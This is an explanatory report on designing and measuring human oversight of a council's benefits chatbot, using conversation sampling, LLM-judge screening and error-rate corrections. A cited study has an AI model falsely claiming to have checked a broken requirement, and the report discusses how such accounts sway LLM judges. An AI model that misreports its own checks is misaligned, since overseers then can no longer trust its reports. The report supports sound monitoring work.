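Splitting the sample after the review does not solve the problem, because each group is small. AOC's method yields 30 conversations a month from each part of the day. If 27 of the 30 night-time conversations went well, the Wilson interval for that group would run from 74% to 97%. Unless AOC combined many months of results, there could be large differences between groups despite its report of constant performance through the day. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about tests of language models. Large benchmarks often consist of small sets of different tasks, and they argue that researchers should analyse each set separately and not rely on the benchmark's total size.

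### The European Data Protection Supervisor's criticisms

The EDPS accepts that people cannot examine every decision in a high-volume system and calls sampling a pragmatic tool, but it has two main criticisms.

The second criticism is that people whose cases nobody samples may suffer from an error or a bias without any immediate way to get it corrected. The risk is greater if the system works badly for a particular group. At AOC, users can file a complaint, ask the chatbot for a support contact, or write to the support staff directly, but these routes help only people who realise that something is wrong.

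The EDPS adds that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed and obscure wider failures of the system. This is true of rare errors and those affecting small groups, but much less true of common errors. If a chatbot gives outdated advice in 5% of its conversations, a random sample of 150 will almost certainly include some of them, and the council can correct the source for everyone. The sample can't identify the other people who have already received the advice, so somebody has to search the logs to find them.

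The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, and it wrote mainly about systems that make decisions about people. Its second criticism therefore applies most strongly to a refused benefit or a lowered credit score, where the person may have a right to an individual review. For a chatbot that explains how to renew a digital certificate, a support desk that is easy to reach may be enough.

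It sets four conditions for a well-designed sample: selection criteria that can reveal differences between groups, closer scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases, a process for turning findings into changes to the system and its operators' training, and openness about the method. AOC does well on changing the system, because staff use the errors they find to change the chatbots' instructions, and on openness, because it publishes its method. But its published method for the random sample gives no extra weight to risky subjects. Adding such cases would require targeted review, and the council would have to count them separately or weight them to avoid distorting the overall rate.

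### What random selection does well

A random sample gives every conversation a known chance of selection, whether or not the user complained or the software raised an alert. Its main advantage is that selection does not depend on anyone's idea of where the problems are.

This makes the estimate unbiased, provided that reviewers judge the conversations correctly. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s VVR Methodology*, a statistical assessment of a YouTube metric, explains that an unbiased estimate is correct on average, though any single estimate can be wrong through the "luck of the draw". Adding AOC's known errors to the sample would bias the estimate. If staff added 20 of them to the 150 random conversations, the success rate would fall to 81%, although the chatbots had not changed.

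Counts of complaints and alerts have the opposite weakness, because they leave out whatever nobody noticed. Of the hate speech that Facebook removed, the share its software found before anyone reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97% by 2021. Facebook (2021) pointed out that this rate did not show how much hate speech the company missed. If software finds 97 posts, users report three and nobody notices another thousand, the software's share is still 97%. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the amount of harmful content that people saw.

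Random samples can also reveal trends when collected over many months. Combining twelve monthly samples of 150 conversations would reduce AOC's margin of error from about 4.5 points to 1.3. The chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations rises to 83% over the year. However, the combined rate is meaningful only if the chatbot stays much the same throughout, and few organisations go a year without changing their chatbot.

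Perhaps the best reason to read random conversations is to find things nobody expected. An alert finds only the kinds of problem its writer thought of. In AOC's sample, more than a third of queries were about things its services do not cover, which is useful to know even if most of those conversations went well. The guide also advises staff who find an error to search the logs for its keyword, so that one example can lead to many others. For the council, one resident who asks about "the flat thing" instead of a housing allowance could expose a gap that no filter was designed to catch.

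### How large platforms measure harmful content

Social media companies have used random samples for years to estimate prevalence, usually defined as the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. They count views because a harmful post that nobody sees does less damage than one that reaches a million people. YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions into a quarterly estimate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that the rate is a better measure of harm than the time taken to remove a video, since a video that stays up for a day may have only 100 views.

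Meta's *Prevalence* describes a similar method for Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers label a sample of views. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta publishes the result as a range with 95% confidence. It samples more heavily from parts of its platforms where violations are more common. For the rarest violations, it finds too few examples to make an estimate and gives only an upper limit, much as the council could say only "below 2%" after a clean sample.

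These estimates are precise because the samples are very large. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% at the end of 2025. A simple random sample would need roughly a million views to produce a range that narrow, although sampling some areas more heavily reduces that number.

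Even a very large sample can produce a false trend if the labelling changes. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of the same kind of content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. Meta also announced that its next reports would reflect its use of AI to measure prevalence. Meta credits better enforcement for the later fall on Facebook, but the new way of measuring could account for part of it.

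The council would face the same problem if it trained its reviewers to notice missing information about late appeals. More conversations would fail review even if the chatbot were no worse. To tell a change in the chatbot from a change in the reviewing, reviewers could apply the new standard to some conversations from before the training. AOC could do this only for conversations from the previous three months.

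Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly, relying on human reviewers. It now measures it every day, with a language model doing most of the labelling and people checking a random part of its work. The system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the kind of content. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level. The council's sample of 150 would probably miss the decline from 91% to 85%, even though that decline would increase failures by two-thirds.

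Pinterest also gives items a higher chance of selection if many people saw them or if its software gives them a high risk score. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If one item is ten times as likely to enter the sample as another with the same number of views, it counts one-tenth as much in the result. Across three policy areas, using the risk scores yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations from the same number of labels.

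A chatbot operator also has to choose a unit to count, since one person may have many conversations, each with many messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures describe what users write, so the share of conversations in which ChatGPT also responds badly must be smaller.

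OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on numbers this low. Besides using real conversations, it tests a model before release on difficult cases chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. The failure rates in those tests are much easier to measure, but they do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

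## Designing conversation review that finds rare and serious failures

Suppose the council can review 400 conversations a month, and its chatbot fails seriously in 20 of its 40,000 monthly conversations. A random sample of 400 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of those failures. The council can do much better with the same staff if software screens every conversation first and people concentrate on the suspicious ones. The plan below divides the 400 reviews this way. Its numbers, like the other calculations for the council in this section, are illustrative.

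| What people review | When | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent flags: the user may still be in danger | At once | 36 |
| Other flags: the software suspects a serious failure | Next working day | 180 |
| Unflagged conversations with a fairly high risk score | A few each working day | 100 |
| All other unflagged conversations, chosen at random | A few each working day | 84 |
| Complaints about the chatbot | On arrival | Extra |

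### Deciding what counts as a serious failure

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI overlooked the scale of disturbing conversations on ChatGPT. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

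The council therefore needs a written list before it chooses any software. Each entry should describe something a reviewer can recognise in a transcript:

- The chatbot gives a wrong appeal deadline.
- The chatbot tells a user who may qualify for a benefit that they do not.
- A user mentions having nowhere to sleep, violence at home or thoughts of suicide, and the chatbot neither hands over to an adviser nor gives an emergency number.
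- The chatbot reveals somebody else's personal information.

The third entry describes an omission. A filter that checks only whether the chatbot's statements are true would miss it.

A testing guide from the University of Notre Dame rates answers as correct, thin, wrong or harmful. "Harmful" covers critical errors, disclosures, and failures to pass on a safety concern. A single harmful answer blocks a chatbot's launch, however good its overall score. The council could likewise list serious failures separately in its monthly report, so that a high success rate can't hide them.

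Some serious failures look like good service. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model variants. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes. At the council, a man might ask how to cancel his benefits because he "won't be needing them", and receive an accurate answer. The reviewers' definitions should include such a case.

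### Screening every conversation

The simplest detector is a list of words such as "homeless" and "eviction". It is cheap to run and predictable, but it misses people who describe their situation in other words. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or flags another model's output, can compare the whole conversation with the council's definitions and the current benefits rules. Either kind of detector should run after every message, because an urgent flag is little use the next day. Above all, it should catch emergencies that the handover triggers missed.

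Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a month it would flag:

- 0.80 × 20 = 16 serious failures
- 0.005 × 39,980 ≈ 200 sound conversations

That makes 216 flags, of which only one in 14 marks a serious failure. OpenAI compares this problem with testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Checking the flags still saves the council's reviewers work, because they would have to read about 2,000 random conversations to find one serious failure.

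A more sensitive setting could easily produce too many flags to review. If the council adjusted the detector to catch 90% of failures and the false positive rate rose to 2%, it would catch two more real failures but produce about 818 flags, more than twice as many as the council can review. The council should set the threshold so that people can read every flag, and then argue for more staff if too many failures still get through.

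### Reading the flags

An urgent flag goes straight to the adviser on duty, who follows the council's escalation rule. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature. Adults can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. When the software detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them. A small trained team reviews the case before any alert goes out. OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour, but its announcement doesn't report how long reviews actually take. The user gets some help without waiting for the reviewers, and the council should design its urgent flags to allow the same.

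Two reports suggest how such a process can break down. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers reported failures in a related system for teenagers. The council should record how long each urgent flag waits, including at night, and treat a growing queue as a fault in the service.

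The other flags can wait until the next working day. Reviewers would then receive about nine flagged and nine unflagged conversations a day, mixed together. The software should not show which ones were flagged until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, because people tend to skim whatever the software has passed as safe. Even so, reviewers who recognise 70% of the failures they read would find only about 11 of the 16 that the detector flagged. If a second reviewer read the doubtful cases, they would find some of the rest.

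Reviewers may also need to see a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside an earlier sign of distress. The company's software therefore writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier warning signs, and keeps it for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a reason to let reviewers open the original messages as well as the summary.

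### Why 184 reviews cannot measure the detector's misses

After reading 216 flags, the council has 184 reviews left. In this example the detector has missed four serious failures, which are somewhere among the 39,784 unflagged conversations. If the council chose all 184 at random from these, the chance of finding at least one of the four would be:

1 − (1 − 184/39,784)^4 ≈ 1.8%

At that rate, the reviewers would find a missed failure about once every four and a half years. The council doesn't know that the true number is four, and it would learn very little from a clean sample. Even if the detector had missed 16 failures, 93% of monthly samples would contain none.

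A sample of 184 without a serious failure is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, or roughly 640 missed failures a month. The detector's sensitivity could therefore be anything from 2% to 100%. A year of clean samples would lower the limit to about 54 missed failures a month, but catching 16 and missing 54 would still mean a sensitivity of only 23%. Reviewers would need to read about 21,000 conversations in a single month to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the four missed failures.

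### Sampling by risk score

The council can use the 184 reviews better if its detector scores every conversation. Suppose 2,000 conversations score just below the threshold for a flag and include three of the four missed failures. Reviewers could read 100 of these and 84 of the remaining 37,784.

| How the council chooses 184 unflagged conversations | Chance of finding a missed failure in one month | In one year |
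|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.8% | 20% |
| 100 with fairly high scores, 84 others | 14% | 85% |

To estimate how many failures the detector misses, the council must weight the results. Each of the 100 conversations represents 20 conversations (2,000 / 100), and each of the 84 represents about 450, so one failure among the 84 would raise that month's estimate by about 450. The estimate would remain unreliable, but the council could use the missed failures it finds to improve the detector.

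This gain depends on whether missed failures tend to have fairly high scores. The conversation with the woman who writes that she has been at her sister's since Tuesday may score close to zero. So the council should keep reading some low-scoring conversations, and it also needs sources of information that do not depend on the detector.

### Complaints and corrections

Complaints are one such source. When a user complains about the chatbot, staff should find the conversation and check whether the detector flagged it. If it didn't, the council has found a miss without reading thousands of transcripts. Users don't complain about errors they never notice, so these cases cannot give the detector's overall sensitivity either. The University of Notre Dame advises making sure somebody reads the feedback, since an unmonitored feedback button is worse than none.

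Notre Dame also recommends recording why each failure happened. The information may be missing or wrong, the chatbot may not have found it, or its instructions may be bad. A different person has to fix each cause. After correcting the source of a wrong appeal deadline, for instance, the maintainer could add the question to a permanent test set.

The maintainer should then run the entire test set again, because a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. Notre Dame suggests 50 to 100 questions in users' own words, with at least 15% to 20% of them edge cases. Staff should write down what a correct answer contains and set the passing standard before they see any results. The guide gives no measurements of how well its advice works.

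### Validating an LLM judge

Before the council relies on an LLM judge, it needs to compare the judge's verdicts with those of subject experts who know the rules. The experts label a set of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The maintainer runs the judge on the same set and calculates its sensitivity and false positive rate separately. The experts then read the disagreements, some of which will come from their own mistakes. The council has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

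A single accuracy figure can be misleading. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts most answers can seem accurate if most of them are correct. In the council's case, a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of conversations, while the detector that catches 16 of the 20 failures would be right about only 99.49%, because of its 200 false flags.

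Finding enough failures for the test set is hard because a random sample would contain, on average, one serious failure per 2,000 conversations. The council could add failures from complaints and from tests before launch, but it should be careful with failures that the judge flagged, because a judge tested only on failures it has already caught will appear to miss almost nothing. The set also needs to be large. If a judge catches 40 of 50 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

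Human labels are not perfect either. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's responses to serious mental health situations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so no judge could agree with all of them. The council will find it easier to check answers about appeal deadlines, which have a right answer, than to judge whether the chatbot responded sensitively to a frightened user.

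### Correcting estimates for the judge's errors

An LLM judge can also estimate the share of all answers that are correct, but its raw score is usually biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical testing, similar to the one for human reviewers in the previous section:

true success rate = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

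Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In one example, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 70%. The two errors cancel out when the chatbot's true success rate is 75%. The judge overestimates the success rate of chatbots below that level and underestimates it for those above.

If this judge accepted 85% of the council's answers, the corrected success rate would be:

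(0.85 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 91.7%

The correction adds uncertainty, because the council must estimate q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of human labels. Suppose experts label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the margin of error on the 91.7% would be about 9 percentage points, even if the judge graded all 40,000 conversations. Grading more conversations by machine would not help, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also points out, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

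If experts labelled 200 random conversations and ignored the judge, the margin of error would be about 4 points. A weak judge can therefore be worse than no judge for measuring an overall success rate. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone, which depends on the success rate and both of the judge's error rates. They suggest starting with a small trial, for example ten answers of each type, and then labelling more of the type that contributes most to the uncertainty. In the council's case, labelling 180 correct and 20 incorrect answers would reduce the margin of error from 9 points to about 7.

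The correction is almost useless for rare failures. If experts confirm that 1,000 conversations are sound and the detector has flagged five of them, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. In a month with 216 flags, the corrected number of serious failures would then be somewhere between zero and about 160. The council should have people read every flagged conversation instead of using a formula to subtract the false flags.

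### Biases in LLM judges

LLM judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, answers they wrote themselves, and views the user has already expressed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists these biases and tests whether judges also accept an answer too readily when the model that wrote it gives a detailed account of how carefully it checked its work.

The researchers gave five language models 19 tasks. In each, an AI assistant had recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as price and service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review on the screen always revealed the problem. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, from no account to a long one with a false claim that it had checked the broken requirement.

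The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, whatever the account said. But they also rejected many good ones. Across all five models, the false alarm rate rose from 39% without an account to 60% with a detailed one. Qwen3's rate rose from 58% to 96% with the longest account, while the rates of two Claude models changed much less. Qwen3 was also almost equally confident when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and when it correctly accepted one, so ignoring its low-confidence rejections would not have removed its mistakes.

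About 60% of the false alarms occurred because the judges couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, that problem disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. For Gemma 3, the false alarm rate without an account fell from 37% to 5%.

When it designs its screen, the council should therefore label every passage from the rules with the benefit and date it applies to, and keep the chatbot's description of its own reasoning away from the judge. Even a 5% false positive rate would produce about 2,000 false flags a month, so the council must measure the rate on its own conversations. The high detection rate is less reassuring than it seems, because the judge always had the evidence available. A judge that receives only an outdated leaflet cannot tell that its deadline is wrong.

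Chen and colleagues also used two LLM judges to classify the reasons for the false alarms, and compared their labels with those of two people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 between the two LLM judges and 0.71 to 0.76 between the judges and the people. The two judges came from the same model family and may share some errors, so agreement between LLM judges does not replace checking them against people.

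### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, combines several of these methods. It answers questions from published guidance and makes no decisions about users. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes three parts to its evaluation:

- **Automated tests** measure each change to the chatbot against prepared questions and answers, partly with LLM judges.
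- **Expert log analysis** brings in content designers and subject specialists from several departments to read conversations and identify faults.
- **Live monitoring** looks for possible safety and quality problems in real use and flags them for people to review.

The team set six criteria for answers: faithfulness to the official source, relevance, accuracy, completeness, consistency, and avoiding harm to the government's reputation. Each new version had to improve at least one of these without making the others worse. The team also avoids fixes that apply to only one question, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and such fixes don't improve its other answers. A council may still need to block a dangerous topic immediately, but it should then look for the general cause.

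Some checks happen before the user sees an answer. One filter blocks inappropriate questions, and a second language model checks the answer for problems such as unwanted advice. Stopping a bad answer with an automated check is better than flagging it afterwards, as long as the check does not block too many good answers.

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record published in October 2025 by the department responsible, covers an earlier test with up to 2,000 users. Under "human review", it says users can see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged to check them. These links are useful, but users are not overseers, and someone who trusts a wrong answer may never open them. The real human oversight here is the expert analysis of logs and the review of flagged cases. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that it was opening the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app. Its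 account of the three methods gives no figures for how many serious failures each one finds or how quickly people read the flagged cases.

### OpenAI's estimates and later safeguards

OpenAI faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Besides its figures on suicidal planning, the company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.07% of them still showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 700,000 people a week.

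These are estimates of users' distress. OpenAI also graded ChatGPT's responses, and estimated that an update had reduced those falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. The two results come from different conversations and different earlier models, so they can't be compared directly. Both suggest an improvement, but neither shows how many harmful responses remain.

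OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the layered process the company had in place by April 2026 for threats of violence. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, or act on a breach of the rules. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

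Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The total shows that the process leads to action, but not how many threats OpenAI missed or how many harmless people it reported. The council would have the same problem if it published only the number of serious failures it had caught. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not specified which measurements it will include.

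### Triggers in hospital records

Hospitals have long used indirect clues to find harm that nobody reported. The best-known method is the Global Trigger Tool, developed by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. Reviewers take a small random sample of patient records, typically 20 a month, and look for "triggers" such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. Because a trigger does not prove that anything went wrong, the reviewer reads the relevant part of the record closely, and a doctor then confirms whether the patient was harmed.

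Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared the trigger tool with two other methods on 795 records from three American hospitals. The tool found 354 cases of harm, an automated search of billing codes found 35, and voluntary reports by staff found four. The result is strong evidence against relying on people to report problems, though the tool counts all harm from medical care, including harm that nobody could have prevented.

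About a third of the patients in that study had suffered harm, so a small random sample was enough to find many cases. The council's serious failures occur in one conversation in 2,000, so it would need to search every conversation for triggers. These might include a user returning within an hour with the same question, asking for a complaint form, or writing "but the letter says". Because these triggers come from the user's behaviour, they can reveal a wrong answer that an LLM judge marked correct.

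### Risk-based review of brokers' messages

FINRA, the regulator of American brokerage firms, requires them to supervise their employees' business messages. Rule 3110, as it took effect in 2014, requires firms to review messages for certain matters, including customer complaints and instructions. For other subjects, each firm decides how much to review based on its business risks. FINRA's 2007 guidance discusses searches for suspicious words, random samples and combinations of the two, but sets no fixed percentage of messages to review.

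The rule is stricter about proof of review. The firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem, and merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. The council could adopt the same standard for its flags.

Word lists miss cases for different reasons in the two settings. A dishonest broker may avoid words that attract attention, while a council's users have no reason to hide their problems but may not use official terms. Both settings need some random review to find what the lists miss. FINRA's approach shows that a regulator can accept selective review, but not how much misconduct such review finds.

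### Privacy

Screening every conversation finds more failures than random sampling but is more intrusive. The software may infer that a user is ill, suicidal or a victim of violence, and a person may then read the conversation. The council should assess these risks before launch, as the GOV.UK Chat team did with its data protection assessment.

Users also need to know that people may read what they write. Cox (2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*) reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. The council should put a short notice at the start of the chat explaining that software checks every conversation, that staff read some of them, and how long the council keeps them.

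Redaction means removing or masking personal details before reviewers see them. GOV.UK Chat checks each question for details in common formats, such as telephone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and if it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. This works for a service that never needs to call anyone back, but it could delay help for a homeless user who types her number so that an adviser can ring her. The council should accept the number and mask it in the reviewer's copy. Masking by format will still miss names, addresses and stories that identify a person.

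The council could store contact details separately from conversations, link the two with a code, and let only a few staff use the code. Staff could then still contact people after a serious mistake. According to DSIT's record, staff need permission to open GOV.UK Chat's stored conversations, and the administration system logs all access for audit. Somebody has to check such a log for it to deter staff from opening conversations out of curiosity.

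### How long to keep conversations

Published retention periods vary widely:

| Service | Retention period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AOC's chatbots in Catalonia | 3 months | AOC masks common identifiers before storage |
| Gorinchem's municipal chatbot | 3 months | Staff immediately delete conversations in which they find personal data |
| GOV.UK Chat, in the 2025 test | 12 months | The period applies even if users clear their history |
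| American brokers' business messages | At least 3 years | Federal record-keeping rules set the minimum |

Gorinchem Municipality's *Chatbot*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, explains that the town keeps conversations for three months so that staff have enough time to monitor them. The town's software cannot keep the statistics for longer than the conversations. Deleting personal data immediately protects privacy, but it could also destroy evidence. A user in an emergency is especially likely to give a name and address, so staff should check for a serious failure before they delete anything.

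The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice justifies keeping analytical data for longer by the need to find problems that the team's own tests missed. Keeping the data for a year gives investigators more time, but it also means a breach would expose more sensitive material.

Deleting conversations after three months may be too soon for the council. Suppose the chatbot gives a user a wrong appeal deadline on 1 March. He appeals in May, learns at the end of the month that he is too late, and complains on 10 June. By then, the council would have deleted the conversation. A six-month limit would cover this case, and the council could keep any conversation connected with a suspected serious failure until the investigation and any appeal have ended.

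The stored record must include the chatbot's replies as well as the user's questions. Rijo describes a Brazilian man whom police arrested after OpenAI passed on information about his conversations. His lawyer, who denies his guilt, argues that investigators received only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's answers. The council should also record which version of the chatbot was running and which documents it used. Otherwise, the maintainer may be unable to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong date.

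## Testing whether the oversight works

To learn whether its overseers prevent any harm, an organisation has to test them on cases whose right answers it already knows, and measure what happens to users. Appointing overseers, training them and giving them a stop button doesn't show whether they prevent harm. In 2025 the EDPS called for standard measures of how well oversight performs. Until such measures exist, each organisation has to choose its own.

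### Activity and effect

Most oversight records describe activity. They show that somebody did the work, which a regulator may want to see. Measures of effect show what changed as a result. For the council with the benefits chatbot, the two might look like this:

| Part of the oversight | Activity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approving drafts | Drafts signed off | Share of faulty drafts caught; share of sound drafts spoiled |
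| Live handover | Alerts answered | Time from the first sign of danger to an adviser's first message |
| Conversation review | Conversations read | Serious faults found; affected users reached before their deadline |
| Training | Courses completed | Faults caught before and after the course |
| Stop button | Procedure written | Time until the last harmful answer |

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a duty that tends to produce records of activity. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this requirement is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The council can more usefully measure how many wrong drafts its advisers approve.

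The council should measure handover time from the user's message, not from the alert, because otherwise the average leaves out emergencies that set off no alert. It should also report the longest waits, since the average can look good even when one user waited an hour.

Harm avoided is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody sees what would have happened without the overseer. Suppose advisers correct 20 wrong appeal deadlines in a month. Eight of the chatbot's drafts gave a date that was too early, so those users would have hurried but lost nothing. The other 12 gave a date after the real deadline, so the advisers saved at most 12 appeals, and probably fewer, because some of those users would have appealed in time anyway. This and the other calculations for the council are illustrations.

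### Why agreement with the AI is ambiguous

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and a statistical formula assigns one of five risk levels, which determine how much protection the woman receives. The officer can then change the level. The EDPS reports that officers followed the system in 95% of cases, which it says may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about their independent judgement.

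Suppose that a tool of this kind is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and that each case has only two possible ratings. Three very different officers would all agree with it 95% of the time:

| Officer | Wrong ratings changed | Right ratings changed | Correct final ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every wrong rating and no others | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Changes 50 ratings at random, without reading the cases | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 905 |
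| Changes only right ratings | 0 | 50 | 900 |

An officer who accepted every rating unread would agree with the tool 100% of the time, so an agreement rate of 95% shows that somebody intervened, but not whether the interventions helped. An officer who changes ratings without really reviewing them can leave more wrong ratings than the tool would have produced alone.

A little extra data would tell these officers apart. Experts could re-rate 20 cases where the officer changed the tool's rating and 100 where the officer accepted it, without seeing the tool's rating or the officer's decision. For the first officer, they would find that all the changes were justified and none of the accepted ratings was wrong. For the second, they would find on average that only one change was justified and five accepted ratings were wrong. Recording the officer's own rating before the tool's appears, and comparing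 agreement on busy and quiet days, would also help. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that decisions are automated where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

The real 95% figure is even harder to interpret. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, is often cited for it but took it from a 2014 publication. Eticas describes the figure in one place as the share of cases in which the score stayed the same, and in another as the share of officers who left the score unchanged. The system has also changed. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new protocol in January 2025, and Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) refers to the current version as VioGén-2. The old figure should not be used to describe current practice.

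In the version that police used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, as Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues explain. Officers who thought the level was too high were therefore counted as agreeing with it. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, interprets the low rate of changes as submission to the machine, but also notes that officers had to write an additional report to justify disagreeing. Some officers may have accepted the level to avoid writing that report.

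Eticas also cites an observation that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload. This is more informative than the 95% figure because it suggests that busy officers reviewed the scores less carefully, unless the scores became more accurate at the same time.

Outcomes don't conclusively show whether the oversight works either. If police protect a woman with a high risk rating and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Eticas points out that researchers cannot set up a control group, for legal, ethical and social reasons. Counts of deaths are also easy to misread. Martínez Garay and colleagues report that 94 of the women killed between 2007 and 2016 had previously gone to the police, and that 64 of them had one of the two lowest ratings. But those two levels contained about 87% of active cases in 2021, and women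 with higher ratings were more likely to be killed. The count alone doesn't show which ratings an attentive officer should have raised.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that the organisation places in an overseer's queue to see whether they catch it. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection (TIP), in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The insertions come at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns at once whether they found or missed the item.

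The EDPS recommends TIP as a way to prevent complacency but gives no figures for its effect. Huegli and colleagues did not evaluate TIP itself, but their experiment with airport screeners also used inserted targets. Experts merged bombs, guns and knives into 144 of 600 images of harmless bags, in proportions similar to those of the airport's own TIP system. Because the researchers knew what each bag contained, they could see that misplaced software alerts affected the detection of knives in particular. A single score for all weapons could have hidden this.

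Nearly a quarter of the bags contained a target, far more than a screener sees at work. Because rare targets are harder to catch, a test with frequent targets may overstate how well staff detect them on the job. The bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments also increased false alarms, so the case for seeding is stronger as a way to measure performance than as a way to reduce inattention.

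Huegli and colleagues also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates from their analysis, which can be reasonable in an experiment about typical performance. But a council that tests its own advisers should look at the lowest results first, because the advisers who got them are still approving drafts.

### A worked example

Suppose the council places 40 faulty drafts among the 2,700 that its advisers check in a month, and they catch 28. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 55% to 82%. If the advisers catch 32 of 40 the next month, the rate rises to 80%, but chance could easily explain the difference. After a year with 480 planted faulty drafts, the margin of error would shrink to about 4 percentage points either way.

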